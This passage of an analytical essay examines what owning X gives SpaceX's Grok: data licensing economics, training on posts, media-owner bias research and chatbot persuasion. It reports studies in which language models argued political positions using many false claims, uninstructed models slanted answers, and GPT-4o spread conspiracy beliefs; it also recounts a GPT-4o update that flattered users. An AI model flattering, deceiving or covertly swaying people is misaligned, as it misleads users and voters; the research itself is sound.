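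X has more control over new posts than over archived ones, because it can cut off a customer's access to the stream but can't take back an archive that a rival has already trained on. A developer without access to X can wait for news reports or use other networks, such as Bluesky, which streams its public posts for free.

Reactions can be useful even to a firm that doesn't own the platform. In 2019, OpenAI used Reddit votes to choose the training text for GPT-2, collecting about 8 million web pages that users had linked to in posts with a score of at least 3. A platform's owner also has records that outsiders can't collect, such as which posts each person scrolled past. Since June 2024, X has let only a post's author see who liked it.

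A developer doesn't need a social platform to collect conversations with its model. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Aaron Chatterji and colleagues, 2025) reports that users sent ChatGPT 18 billion messages a week in July 2025, or about 2.6 billion a day, seven times X's 350 million daily posts. Rated conversations are valuable enough that X excludes them from its training opt-out. If someone who has opted out gives a Grok answer a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, X and xAI may still train on that conversation.

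More feedback isn't always better, though. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update that flattered users, and later said that a new training signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had contributed to the flattery.

### Selling access or withholding it

In June 2025, a little over two months after xAI bought X, X changed its developer agreement to forbid customers from using its posts to train or fine-tune a foundation model. X still sells access to posts for other uses, and SpaceX describes the licences as a right to "access, search, and analyze" old and new posts for up to two years. Some customers pay a fixed monthly fee, and others pay based on their sales of products built on the data.

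The ban is easier to enforce against customers who sign the agreement than against scrapers. In 2024, a US judge dismissed X's first complaint against Bright Data, a company that sells scraped web data, partly because X doesn't own its users' posts.

X answers "No" on its help page to the question of whether X or xAI sells users' data. Licensing access to public posts may not count as a sale in the company's terms, but it does bring in money. SpaceX reports that this revenue rose by $90 million in 2024 and by $88 million in 2025. It doesn't give a total in its discussion of the results, but its accounts set limits on one:

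2025 licensing = 2023 licensing + $90 million + $88 million

The total for 2025 must therefore be at least $178 million. The accounting line that includes licensing came to $638 million in 2023, so the 2025 total can't exceed $816 million. The minimum is probably much too low, because in 2021, before Musk bought the company, Twitter reported about $570 million from data licensing and other non-advertising sources. Even $816 million would be only 4.4 percent of SpaceX's 2025 revenue. Growth has also slowed, from an average of $22 million a quarter in 2025 to $12 million in the first quarter of 2026.

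Whether X should also sell training rights depends on how much its own AI products would lose. Selling pays if

L > φ × V

where L is what rivals would pay, V is what the owner earns from its own AI products, and φ is the share of V that it would lose once rivals had the data.

Reddit's deal with Google gives a rough idea of L. Reuters reported in 2024 that Google had agreed to pay Reddit about $60 million a year for its content. If four rivals each paid X that much, L would be about $240 million a year. The closest public figure for V is the rest of the revenue line that contains data licensing. That remainder is mostly subscriptions, and it came to between $541 million and $1,179 million in 2025, depending on how much of the line was licensing. Withholding the data would then pay only if exclusivity protected more than 44 percent of that revenue at the low figure, or more than 20 percent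 at the high one.

That condition is demanding, and the true one may be stricter. Social Media Today counts 1.9 million Grok subscribers, fewer than half as many as subscribe to X, and many of X's subscribers probably don't pay for Grok's answers. Subscriptions also cost more to serve than licences do. But SpaceX is counting on growth. If it expects this revenue to grow tenfold, the threshold falls to between 2 and 4 percent, and keeping the posts from rivals looks much more sensible.

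The same condition explains why Reddit sells its data. It had no large chatbot business to protect, so its V was close to zero. Before going public in 2024, Reddit disclosed data licences worth $203 million in total over two to three years. It made a deal with OpenAI that May. In 2023, when an investor predicted that Reddit would get $25 million to $100 million from every model developer that wanted its posts, Musk replied "They're right", according to Mollman. The reported Google price is within that range.

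Google trains its own models on YouTube videos, while YouTube's terms forbid bulk downloading without permission. Since December 2024, creators have been able to let outside companies train on their videos, but the setting is off by default. A rival therefore has to persuade millions of creators to turn it on, and even then it needs a way to get the files.

Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti examined what society loses when firms keep data to themselves in *Nonrivalry and the Economics of Data* (2020). Data is nonrival, meaning that one firm's use leaves just as much for everyone else, so ten developers can train on the same post. Broad use can therefore bring large gains. In their model, however, firms that own data hoard it because they fear a competitor will replace them, and they give too little weight to privacy. When consumers own the data in the model, they sell it to many firms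 but hold back what they consider private, and the outcome is close to the best possible.

X's users have only part of that power. They can refuse to let xAI train on their posts, but they can't sell X's archive to Anthropic. Jones and Tonetti's result also depends on consumers being able to bargain over their data with little effort or expense, which is unlikely when a single post is worth a fraction of a cent.

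### When more users' data stop helping

In *Data-Enabled Learning, Network Effects, and Competitive Advantage* (2023), Andrei Hagiu and Julian Wright model two firms that improve their products by learning from customers' data. They distinguish learning across users, where one person's data improve the product for others, from learning within a user, where a person's data improve it only for that person. How well either kind protects a leader depends on the shape of the learning curve. If improvement levels off early, a rival needs only enough data to reach that point to catch up.

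In an earlier article for managers, they contrasted smart thermostats with driver-assistance systems. A thermostat learns a household's preferences in a few days, so data from millions of customers gives its maker little protection against competitors. A driver-assistance system has to handle rare, dangerous situations, and more driving keeps revealing new ones.

Search engines have both kinds of problem. Suppose an engine has to learn from clicks which of two links people prefer. If preferences are close to evenly split, the typical error in its estimate after n searches is about

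√(0.25 / n)

If the leader has four times as much data as its rival, it might have seen a common query 1,000 times and the rival 250 times. Their errors are then 1.6 and 3.2 percentage points, and both engines will usually pick the better link. For a rare query that the leader has seen eight times and the rival twice, the errors are 18 and 35 points, so the rival is close to guessing.

In an experiment reported in *How Important Are User-Generated Data for Search Result Quality?*, Tobias Klein and colleagues kept a small search engine's algorithm fixed and varied the amount of user data it received. With enough data, the engine produced results about as good as Google's, and the remaining differences came mainly from less popular queries.

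Old data seem to matter less. Lesley Chiou and Catherine Tucker's *Search Engines and Data Retention* (2017) studied changes in how long Yahoo and Bing kept their search logs, and found little evidence that shorter storage made results less accurate. *Sources of Market Power in Web Search* (2025), by Hunt Allcott and colleagues, estimated that giving Bing access to Google's query and click data would raise Bing's market share only modestly.

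Using data from Yahoo, Maximilian Schäfer and Geza Sapi found in *Complementarities in Learning from Data* (2023) that search results improved faster with additional searches when the engine knew more about the people searching. An owner that can link someone's posts, reactions and chats may therefore learn more from each than a rival that has only one of the three.

A language model depends less on clicks than a search engine does, because it can answer a rare question from a single good document. What Grok learns about each user may be a more durable advantage than what it learns from users as a whole. People have a reason to stay with a chatbot that has years of data on their interests, even if another company's model is better at mathematics.

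### Posts as training text

Training on posts clearly helps a model understand other posts. Dat Quoc Nguyen and colleagues trained BERTweet (2020) on 850 million English tweets, and it beat comparable models trained on general text at tasks such as classifying tweets and finding names in them. It is much less clear that training on posts improves a model's reasoning.

Xing and colleagues tested this by further training four small models, with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters, on Twitter posts from 2021 to 2023. In one version, the "junk" posts were shorter than 30 tokens and had more than 500 likes, replies and shares, while the control posts were longer than 100 tokens and had none. In the other, OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini sorted posts by content, marking clickbait and superficial claims as junk. Its labels matched those of human raters 76 percent of the time. Xing and colleagues used equal amounts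 of junk and control text, then gave every model the same brief training in following instructions.

The table gives scores out of 100 for Meta's Llama 3 8B model on school science questions answered step by step and on a test of finding information in long texts.

| Test and definition of junk | Before posts | No junk | 20% | 50% | 80% | All junk |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Science, by popularity and length | 77.2 | 72.1 | 71.2 | 69.3 | 64.1 | 57.2 |
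| Science, by content | 77.2 | 76.6 | 77.6 | 77.3 | 77.6 | 67.7 |
| Long texts, by popularity and length | 93.9 | 89.7 | 89.7 | 80.0 | 79.0 | 71.0 |
| Long texts, by content | 93.9 | 93.8 | 93.4 | 93.0 | 92.9 | 86.2 |

Short, popular posts did the most damage. Popularity had an effect separate from length. Sorting posts by popularity alone produced a 16.6-point gap on the science questions, while sorting by length alone produced a 10-point gap. This is awkward for a platform whose software promotes posts that get reactions, though a firm that knows which posts went viral can also leave them out.

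In the "No junk" column, long posts that nobody had reacted to lowered both scores, and posts that GPT-4o-mini classified as good left them almost unchanged. No mixture raised the science score by more than 0.4 points. In this experiment, training on even the better Twitter posts did almost nothing to improve the model's performance on science or long documents.

Xing and colleagues argue that popularity doesn't measure a text's quality, so its effect on the models wasn't a foregone conclusion. That is a fair answer to the objection of "garbage in, garbage out", but it doesn't address how much the effect depends on the amount of junk. The models trained only on posts for a while, which no developer would do with a flagship model. The popularity test used about 1.2 million tokens of junk, whereas xAI trained Grok 4.5 on more than 10 trillion tokens of all kinds. With 20 percent junk, the science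 score fell by less than a point compared with no junk.

It is also unclear whether the models lost ability or picked up a habit of skipping their reasoning. Most of the wrong answers the researchers examined left out some or all of the reasoning, as one might expect from a model trained on thousands of one-line posts. After six rounds in which GPT-4o-mini criticised the answers and the model tried again, the skipping fell to about its original level. But GPT-4o-mini is a stronger model, and its hints may have supplied part of the reasoning.

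Retraining on 50,000 examples of instructions with good answers repaired less of the damage, and the best science score was still 17.3 points below the original. But those examples came from Alpaca, a dataset with mostly brief answers, so they were poorly suited to repairing a model that had stopped reasoning at length. The experiment gives good reason to filter viral posts, but it is poor evidence that X's posts have harmed Grok.

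Other social posts can be very good training text. In *DataComp-LM* (2024), Jeffrey Li and colleagues trained a filter to pick out well-written web pages. Their examples of good writing were popular answers from a Reddit forum where people explain things in simple terms, together with sample instructions and answers. Models trained on the filtered pages did better than those trained on pages chosen by the other filters they tried. Popularity was a good sign of quality there because the forum's voters reward clear explanations, whereas people on X can like a post for a joke, an insult or a celebrity's name.

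### General ability

At the end of 2026, the strongest public models come from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Of the three, only Google owns a large social platform. Grok trails them despite its developer's ownership of X, and Meta is not among them although its platforms are far larger than X. So owning a large social platform is neither necessary nor sufficient for producing a leading model.

These outcomes don't rule out that X has helped Grok, which might be further behind without it. The companies also differ in computing power, staff and research methods, and xAI started years after its main rivals. There are too few companies to separate the effect of X from the effects of these other differences.

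A rough calculation suggests that X's text adds little. If the mix of posts hasn't changed since 2023, people write about 140 million original posts and replies a day. At 30 tokens each, the median in Xing and colleagues' data, that comes to 1.5 trillion tokens a year, or 15 percent of a 10-trillion-token training set. Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind, in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), estimated that the part of a model's prediction error that depends on the number of training tokens, D, is about

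411 / D^0.28

Adding 15 percent to 10 trillion tokens lowers this from 0.094 to 0.090, which is equivalent to raising the probability the model gives the correct token from 50 percent to 50.2 percent. The formula comes from much smaller models, and it treats posts as being as useful as the rest of the data, which overstates their value. It also leaves out facts that appear only on X, for which a small amount of text can matter a great deal.

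SpaceX itself has been looking for other data. In June 2026, it agreed to buy Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, for $60 billion. That is nearly twice the $33 billion at which xAI had valued X a year earlier, though the price also covers Cursor's customers and staff. An AI developer can tell which coding records are worth learning from by checking whether the program passes its tests, and posts have no equivalent check.

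Grok 4.5 had been trained on Cursor's data by its release in July, according to IT之家's *马斯克：SpaceX的工程数据将被用于训练Grok大模型* (2026). That article treats SpaceX's purchase of Cursor as complete, but in August SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that SpaceX still expected to close it in the third quarter. If SiliconANGLE's report is right, SpaceX obtained useful training data from a company it didn't yet own. Even Musk rated Grok 4.5 only roughly level with Anthropic's Opus 4.7, which was built without a social platform.

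Musk also said in July that the next Grok would learn from SpaceX's "world-class engineering data", except for material that US arms-export rules restrict. Few rivals could buy similar data. IT之家 expects the training data to leave out rocket engines and guidance but to include manufacturing methods, materials science and the design of Starlink hardware.

In September, *SpaceX weighs buying data from troubled startups to train its AI models* (Constantin, 2026) relayed a Bloomberg report that SpaceX had held informal talks about buying the customer and operational records of failing or defunct startups. Constantin calls this a change of direction for a unit that had trained Grok on posts and the work of in-house specialists. The template for such deals is Google's $10 million offer for the records of Spirit, a collapsed airline, which included 100 million emails and 500 million chat messages.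 X gets that many posts in less than two days, but the airline's messages record people doing a job over months or years, which is closer to the work companies now want AI to do.

SpaceX's computing power seems to be worth far more to rivals than X's posts. Anthropic has a deal to rent SpaceX's computers for about $15 billion a year, according to Morningstar's *A deleted disclosure in SpaceX’s IPO filing*. SiliconANGLE reported that cloud contracts brought in $1.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026. That is about twice the most that X can have earned from data licences in all of 2025. One customer, apparently Anthropic, accounted for 19.5 percent of SpaceX's revenue that quarter, according to The Next Web's *Elon Musk said SpaceX will hit $1trn in revenue by 2030*.

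Morningstar argues that if Grok were SpaceX's real advantage, Anthropic would be the last company to which SpaceX would rent the servers that train it. SpaceX could answer that it was renting out idle machines and keeping what it values more. But its spending suggests that it needs more than X's posts. Its AI unit's research and development cost $5.1 billion in 2025, over four times as much as in 2024, and SpaceX attributes most of the increase to computing. X's data probably give Grok a small advantage in general ability, and one that money can replace.

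### Breaking news

X's advantage is more convincing for breaking news, but it is brief. Suppose 5 percent of all questions to a chatbot concern events from the past 24 hours, and X is an hour ahead of other sources. If people ask those questions at an even rate over the 24 hours after an event, the lead affects one in 24 of them, or about 0.2 percent of all questions. If they ask half of them in the first hour, it affects 2.5 percent. The share is much higher among people who tag Grok under a post that has just appeared, so X's data are most valuable to people already on X.

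Early access to posts also exposes a model to the mistakes in them. The Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab analysed about 130,000 posts by Grok during the war between Israel and Iran in June 2025 and found that Grok struggled to identify fake images and gave contradictory verdicts on an AI-generated video of a bombed airport. A rival that waited an hour for a news agency's report might have answered correctly.

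Rivals can narrow the gap by paying news agencies and publishers, as OpenAI has done, or by searching the web more often. But they can't easily get the first posts from the scene unless X offers them access on terms they accept, so Grok has a speed advantage on breaking news. Whether Grok is also more accurate depends on how well it tells witnesses from hoaxers, which takes more than access to more posts.

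### Video

Video is the part of a platform's archive most likely to give its owner a lasting advantage. A model can learn how liquids move from a clip of milk pouring into a glass, and the clip will be as useful in ten years as it is today. Outside the big platforms, good video is also much scarcer than text. YouTube has said that people upload more than 500 hours of video every minute.

Rivals have still taken some platform data. The New York Times reported in 2024 that OpenAI had transcribed more than a million hours of YouTube videos to get text for GPT-4. People upload about that much to YouTube every day and a half. Google can train on far more, and it knows which parts of a video people replayed or skipped.

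Several other makers of strong video generators own video platforms, including ByteDance, which runs Douyin, and Kuaishou, whose generator is called Kling. Yet in December 2025 the American company Runway, which has no such platform, took first place with its Gen-4.5 model in a public ranking based on blind votes, ahead of Google and OpenAI. In 2024, 404 Media reported that Runway had trained an earlier model on thousands of YouTube videos, so its success may be better evidence that Google has weak control over YouTube's videos than that they are worth little for training. If YouTube could stop such copying, Google's lead in data would matter more than it has so far.

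## What media owners do with their outlets, and how far audiences follow

X's posts may add little to Grok's general ability, but owning both X and Grok lets SpaceX influence what people read. Newspaper and television owners have had that kind of power for much longer. Researchers have measured how some of them used it and how many votes it changed, which provides a useful comparison for chatbots.

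### Owners with money at stake

In February 1996, the US Congress passed the Telecommunications Act, which loosened the limits on how many television stations one company could own. In *Corporate ownership and news bias*, Gilens and Hertzman (2000) compared coverage of the change in newspapers whose owners would gain from it with coverage in newspapers whose owners would not. They found that the coverage differed substantially, and that the papers whose owners would gain said less about the possible harm.

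All the newspapers covered the same law in the same months, so different events can't explain the gap. It could still reflect other differences between the companies, because those with television stations may also have had different readers and newsrooms.

The same act gave existing broadcasters free use of frequencies worth $11 billion to $70 billion. Snider and Page concluded in *Does Media Ownership Affect Media Stands?* that owners' interests affected coverage of this provision too. They warned against generalising from the case, because owners rarely have so much money at stake in one story.

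### What changed when Sinclair bought stations

A takeover is a better test because researchers can compare the same station before and after. Sinclair Broadcast Group, which owned many local television stations and had a conservative reputation, bought Bonten Media Group's stations on September 1, 2017. Ten of them, in seven markets, had their own news programmes.

In *Local News and National Politics*, Martin and McCrain (2019) analysed transcripts from 743 stations between June and December of that year, divided into 7.4 million segments of two and a half minutes. Software sorted the segments by topic. To measure slant, they compared the stations' phrases with those of members of Congress and scored them on DW-NOMINATE, the −1 to +1 scale that Koch and Posztos used for politicians.

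The table shows how the stations changed after the sale, calculated from estimates that compare stations in the same markets.

| Measure | Rival stations | Stations Sinclair bought | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Share of news on national politics | −1.4 points | +1.7 points | +3.1 points |
| Share of news on local politics | −0.7 points | −2.0 points | −1.3 points |
| Slant | −0.021 | +0.002 | +0.023 |
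| Households watching a programme | +986 | +380 | −606 |

The extra coverage of national politics equals about a quarter of what a typical station broadcast. The difference in slant is tiny compared with the differences in Congress, but it equals about one standard deviation among local stations, which vary little in slant.

The table shows that Sinclair's new stations hardly moved that autumn while their rivals moved left. Martin and McCrain call this a rightward shift, which it was relative to the rivals. The result depends on assuming that the new stations would also have moved left if Sinclair had not bought them. The two groups had followed similar trends before the sale, which supports the assumption, though three months of data on ten stations is not much.

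The change did not measurably increase viewership. The drop of 606 households is too small to distinguish from zero, and the data rule out a gain of more than about 700. Stations that Sinclair had owned for longer drew about 7,400 fewer households than their local competitors, a gap equal to nearly 30 percent of a typical programme's audience.

Sinclair seems to have accepted this because it owns stations all over the country and can produce national news cheaply by making a segment once and showing it on all of them. Its stations increased their coverage of foreign policy and of scandals around President Trump by similar amounts, whereas a purely partisan owner would have played down the scandals. They did not add crime stories, which need local reporters.

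Sinclair required its stations to run certain segments, many of which featured Boris Epshteyn, a former official in Trump's White House. Neutral segments would have cost no more to distribute, so saving money doesn't explain why the coverage leaned right. *The Effect of Media on House Elections in the US* (2025) cites later research that linked Sinclair's presence to lower approval of Democratic presidents' administrations and more conservative election results.

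An AI developer that owns a social platform can make the same kind of saving. xAI could use X's posts without paying another company for them, so Grok might have come to rely on X even under an owner with no political aims. The owner's politics would then affect which posts Grok found there.

### Two studies that found little or no owner bias

The phrase-counting method came from *What Drives Media Slant?* (Gentzkow and Shapiro, 2010), which applied it to 433 American daily newspapers with 74 percent of the country's daily circulation. For example, in Congress in 2005, Republicans said "death tax" 365 times and "estate tax" 46 times, while Democrats said "death tax" 35 times and "estate tax" 195 times. Republicans therefore chose "death tax" 89 percent of the time, and Democrats 15 percent. On this pair alone, a newspaper that wrote "death tax" half the time would fall about midway between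 the parties.

The politics of a newspaper's potential readers explained roughly 20 percent of the variation in slant. Ownership explained about 4 percent, which was not statistically significant. Papers with the same owner differed in slant according to their readers' politics, and companies' political donations did not predict their papers' slant. On average, papers' slant was close to the most profitable level.

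To check whether newspapers' slant had shaped their readers' politics rather than the reverse, Gentzkow and Shapiro predicted each area's politics from how often people there went to church, which a newspaper is unlikely to change. The predicted politics were still related to the newspapers' slant.

But their estimate for owners may be too low. The ownership data are from 2000 and the articles from 2005, so the analysis assigns the wrong owner to any paper sold in between. An index built from a year of partisan phrases would also miss a paper that buried a few stories about its owner's business. The newspapers in Gilens and Hertzman's study could have misreported a law on television stations and still looked neutral on this measure.

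DellaVigna and Hermle (2017), in *Does Conflict of Interest Lead to Biased Coverage?*, looked for that narrower kind of favour in film reviews. News Corp owned both the Wall Street Journal and the film studio 20th Century Fox, and Time Warner owned both Time magazine and Warner Bros. News Corp's critics appeared to favour Fox films, but critics at the Journal might simply have liked the kind of film that Fox makes. DellaVigna and Hermle therefore used individual ratings from MovieLens, a recommendation site, to match each film with similar ones from other studios, and the apparent favouritism disappeared. In an earlier version of the paper, they could rule out a bias as small as one extra star, out of four, for every 13 films.

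### When slant is cheap for the owner

DellaVigna and Hermle credit reputation and competition for the honest reviews. Readers can easily catch a biased film critic because they can see the film and compare dozens of other reviews. Few readers in 1996 could have noticed that their newspaper had left out an argument against a law on station ownership. The free frequencies were also worth billions, far more than the few extra tickets a kind review sells.

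Competition also seems to restrain owners in hard news. *Media Ownership and News Coverage of International Conflict*, by Matthew Baum and Yuri Zhukov, found that newspapers followed the coverage of other papers with the same owner less closely where the local market offered more diverse hard news, and more closely in countries without a free press.

That restraint is weaker when politics is bundled with other content. Martin and McCrain point out that local television news combines politics with weather, sport and crime, which a change of owner affects less, so viewers may put up with politics they would not have chosen. People also use X for football and jokes, and chatbots for recipes and code, so someone who dislikes Grok's answers about immigration may keep using it for everything else.

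Gentzkow and Shapiro's finding that owners have a small average effect on slant is therefore weak reassurance about Musk. If most newspaper owners mainly want profit, the average effect can be small even if a few owners slant coverage for other reasons. Musk's position is more like that of the owners who did slant coverage. He has large political and commercial stakes, other shareholders can't outvote him, and readers can't easily tell what an answer has left out.

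### How many votes television moved

An owner can slant the news without changing anyone's mind, but there is evidence that slanted news moves votes. The best-known evidence comes from the spread of Fox News, a conservative cable channel that reached 20 percent of US towns between October 1996 and November 2000. In *The Fox News Effect*, DellaVigna and Kaplan found that which towns got the channel seemed largely a matter of chance, after adjusting for other differences between them. Across 9,256 towns, the Republican share of the presidential vote rose by 0.4 to 0.7 percentage points more in towns that got Fox News than in those that did not.

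The share of viewers whom the channel persuaded is roughly

extra Republican votes / (extra viewers × share of them not already voting Republican)

*The Fox News Effect* (2007) estimates that Fox News persuaded between 3 and 28 percent of the viewers who would not otherwise have voted Republican. The range is wide because it is unclear how many people were watching. Suppose the channel added 0.5 points to a town's Republican vote, and half of its viewers would not otherwise have voted Republican. If the audience includes only regular viewers, and they made up 5 percent of the town, Fox News persuaded 20 percent of those it could. If the audience also includes occasional viewers, and the total was 30 percent of the town, the figure drops to 3 percent.

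Martin and Yurukoglu (2017), in *Bias in Cable News*, used a different accident, Fox News's position in each cable company's channel lineup. A better position gets a channel more viewers, and positions were unrelated to the local traits that predict how people vote. Among people who watched an extra 2.5 minutes a week because of the channel's position, the Republican vote share rose by 0.3 percentage points.

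That is a small effect from very little viewing, and the effect grows with more viewing. Yurukoglu told the American Economic Association that, in their model, removing a cable news channel would swing vote shares by up to 6 or 7 percent in later years. That figure depends on how the model represents people's choice of channels and changes in their views over time, so it is less certain than the 0.3 points.

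Newspapers seem to sway voters less than television does. Prat (2015), in *Media Power*, cites work by Gentzkow, Shapiro and Michael Sinkinson on American newspapers that opened or closed between 1869 and 2004. Their work ruled out even moderate effects of partisan papers on the parties' vote shares. Prat also cites a study of the Russian television channel NTV, which found a larger effect than Fox News had. An experiment by Gauthier and colleagues found an effect on X as well, where the ranked feed moved some users' opinions to the right.

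### Prat's measure of media power

Andrea Prat, an economist at Columbia University, wanted to compare owners whose outlets range from newspapers to websites. Counting each outlet's audience is misleading because it ignores what else those people read and watch. Prat starts from a source's attention share, which for one person is 1 divided by the number of news sources the person uses. To get an owner's attention share, a, Prat adds up the shares of all the owner's sources for each voter, then averages over all voters.

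Prat's Knight First Amendment Institute essay *Measuring and Protecting Media Plurality in the Digital Age* describes two hypothetical television channels that each reach half of a country. The first channel's viewers get no other news, so its attention share is 50 percent. The second channel's share is 18.75 percent because its viewers also read newspapers and websites.

Prat then asks how bad an election result an owner could bring about in the worst case, where the owner cares only about electing candidate A and voters suspect nothing. In the simplest version, each voter remembers one news item and votes accordingly. If a fraction q of honest items favour candidate B, then B receives (1 − a)q of the votes and loses if this is below one half. The largest q at which B still loses is 1 / (2(1 − a)). With honest news, B would have won by 2q − 1, so the biggest winning margin that the owner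 can overturn is

power = a / (1 − a)

News Corp's media power in 2012 came to 22 percentage points, which implies an attention share of 18 percent. Prat explains in *Can we measure media power?* that a party that would have lost by 61 to 39 with neutral reporting could then win with News Corp's support. The other party would keep 82 percent of its 61 points, leaving it with about 50.

When Prat used the Fox News estimates to set how trusting voters are, he found that 91 percent were immune to manipulation. This lowers News Corp's effective attention share from 18 percent to about 1.6 percent, and its power to about 1.6 points. Prat calculated that this still gave News Corp a 9 percent chance of swinging a presidential election.

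The same arithmetic shows what a chatbot can add to a platform. Suppose 60 of 100 voters get their news from television and a newspaper, 30 use television, a newspaper and X, and 10 use X and a newspaper. The owner of X has an attention share of (30 × 1/3 + 10 × 1/2) / 100, or 15 percent. The table shows what happens if the last 10 voters start asking Grok about the news.

| Sources used by the last 10 people | Owner's attention share | Largest margin it could overturn |
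| --- | --- | --- |
| X and a newspaper | 15% | 17.6 points |
| X, a newspaper and Grok | 16.7% | 20 points |
| X and Grok | 20% | 25 points |

Grok adds most to the owner's influence when it replaces an independent source, and it would add nothing for someone who already got all their news from X. These are worst-case figures. With 91 percent of voters immune, the 25 points fall to less than 2.

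Even a modest share of attention can matter in a close election. According to Columbia Business School, Prat and Patrick Kennedy found that all 36 countries they studied had a media organisation with an attention share of at least 8 percent. If a quarter of voters are naive, such an organisation can move 1 percent of the vote from one side to the other, changing the margin by 2 points. Facebook was among the three most powerful media organisations in 14 countries. Prat cautions that users and their friends partly decide what appears in their feeds, so Facebook's share is hard to compare with a broadcaster's.

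### Chatbots told to persuade

Prat's measure gives equal weight to a chatbot conversation and a television bulletin. Two large sets of experiments published in December 2025 suggest that the conversation may be more persuasive.

In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence*, published in Science, Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues ran experiments with 76,977 people in Britain in which 19 language models argued for positions on 707 political issues. A conversation moved opinions 41 to 52 percent more than a written message from the same model, and over a third of the effect remained a month later.

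Information about the person being persuaded added less than half a percentage point to the effect on average. Training a model to persuade raised its effect by up to 51 percent, and telling it which strategy to use raised it by up to 27 percent. The most successful strategy was to fill answers with facts and evidence, though much of it was wrong. When GPT-4o used this strategy, the share of its claims that were accurate fell from 78 to 62 percent. Extra training also made a small open model about as persuasive as GPT-4o, so an owner wouldn't need the best model to run an effective campaign.

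In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, published in Nature, Hause Lin and colleagues tested persuasion in real elections. In the United States, 2,306 people talked with a model that argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump about two months before the 2024 vote. The pro-Harris model moved Trump supporters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, and the pro-Trump model moved Harris supporters 1.5 points towards him. In Canada and Poland, the models moved opposing voters by about 10 points. As in Hackenburg's experiments, much of the effect came from facts, and models that weren't allowed to use them persuaded far less. In all three countries, the models that supported the right-leaning candidate made more false claims.

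These shifts can't be compared directly with the Fox News estimates, which measure votes. A 3.9-point change in how warmly a Trump supporter rates Harris may not change any votes. The participants had also agreed to discuss politics with an AI, whereas most people who ask a chatbot for help aren't thinking about politics.

A slanted product may not be designed to persuade anyone. In an earlier experiment closer to that situation, *Hidden Persuaders* (2024), Yujin Potter and colleagues had 935 registered American voters discuss the candidates with models that had no instruction to persuade. The models' responses still favoured Joe Biden, and his lead over Trump among the participants grew from 0.7 to 4.6 points.

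In three experiments reported in January 2026, Thomas Costello and colleagues tested whether a model is more persuasive when it argues for the truth. They had 2,724 Americans discuss a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with GPT-4o, which had instructions to argue for or against it. The model was about as good at spreading the belief as at weakening it, even with OpenAI's safeguards in place. But it was much less able to promote conspiracy theories when its instructions allowed only accurate information. An owner willing to require accuracy could therefore limit a model's power to mislead.

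### Grok as a fact-checker

Grok may influence opinion most directly when it judges other people's posts. In Bobek and colleagues' sample, 17.8 percent of requests asked Grok to verify something, and 38 percent of exchanges concerned politics. Migliarini and colleagues found that users often treat Grok as an authority in political disputes. In one exchange, a user asked which of three Nigerian politicians it would choose on competence and credibility, and it picked Peter Obi, which would be called an endorsement if a newspaper did it.

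In an early version of their study, Renault, Mosleh and Rand found that Grok agreed with professional fact-checkers about 54 percent of the time, the figure Bobek and colleagues quote. The professionals agreed with one another 64 percent of the time on the same posts, so Grok was clearly less reliable. That gap nearly disappeared in a later version of the study, which included more posts.

Professionals agreed with each other around 60 percent of the time, so many of these posts had no obvious verdict. Grok can therefore match the professionals and still be wrong, and it may give a user who wants a plain yes or no more certainty than the evidence supports.

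Renault and colleagues also found that people who ask Grok for fact-checks are more likely to be Republicans than those who ask Perplexity's bot. Yet Grok, like Perplexity, rated posts by Republicans as false more often than posts by Democrats. That would be unlikely if Grok simply favored its owner's side, although it could still have been more lenient than an independent checker on particular subjects.

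In a survey experiment with 1,592 Americans, fact-checks by Grok and Perplexity made people's beliefs more accurate by about as much as professional ones did. When participants knew which bot had written the check, their responses split along party lines for Grok but not for Perplexity. Some people evidently judge Grok's answers partly by who owns it. This limits how far Musk could use Grok to win over his opponents, but would not stop him from influencing people who already trust him.

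Bobek and colleagues cite work by Chae and Tewksbury (2026) in which knowing that AI wrote a fact-check did not necessarily make it less persuasive.

### Private answers and public comparison

Martin and McCrain could detect Sinclair's influence because a company sells transcripts of what stations broadcast. Gentzkow and Shapiro searched newspaper archives. In both cases, everyone in an outlet's audience received the same words, and researchers could look them up later.

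No such archive exists for private conversations with a chatbot. A chatbot's answers can also depend on the user's politics, as Timoneda found with abortion. An owner could slant answers only for undecided voters in one state, and auditors who tested the model from elsewhere would not detect it. Hackenburg's results suggest that tailoring arguments to each person makes them only slightly more persuasive, so the owner would benefit more from outsiders being unable to see the slant. Grok's public replies on X are easier to audit, so its private chats are the greater concern.

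Unlike a 1990s newspaper reader in a town with a single daily, users can put the same question to several models within a minute, often for free. In the early version of Renault and colleagues' study, Grok and Perplexity gave the same verdict on a post 53 percent of the time, and in about 14 percent of cases one called it true and the other called it false. A user who sees two bots contradict each other knows that at least one is wrong, but still has to work out which. Comparing models also helps less when they draw on the same sources, as several do when they cite Grokipedia.

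### When Grok contradicts Musk

A newspaper owner can stop an article before it appears, but Musk usually sees Grok's public answers when everyone else does, and some have embarrassed him.

In March 2025, Grok told users that it had called Musk a top spreader of misinformation on X. That June, when asked about political violence, it said right-wing violence had been more frequent and deadly since 2016. Musk replied "Major fail, as this is objectively false" and said he was working on it. Less than three weeks later, xAI was using the July 6 prompt. When The New York Times tested Grok with that prompt, Grok associated the left with more violent incidents.

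Grok's answers also favored a rival of Musk in a business dispute. In August 2025, Musk accused Apple of making it impossible for any AI company except OpenAI to reach first place in its App Store. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, responded that Musk reportedly manipulated X to benefit himself and his companies. When users asked Grok who was right, it answered that Altman was, noting that other companies' AI apps had reached first place. Musk then posted a screenshot in which OpenAI's ChatGPT named him as the more trustworthy of the two men.

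Migliarini and colleagues' data contain a milder case, in which Grok criticised its owner's conduct without disputing a factual claim he had made. When a user pressed Grok about X's blocking of Turkish opposition accounts, it answered that X was complying with Turkish law to avoid a ban. It added that this served President Erdoğan's censorship goals "despite Musk's free speech stance".

Such answers show that owning a model doesn't guarantee that its answers will agree with the owner. A model trained on trillions of words absorbs what newspapers, courts and critics have written about its owner, and a prompt only partly overrides that. But these cases became known because they were surprising, so they don't show how often Grok contradicts Musk. Finke and Casper's test, which didn't rely on viral examples, found that xAI's models were the most lenient of all towards their own developer.

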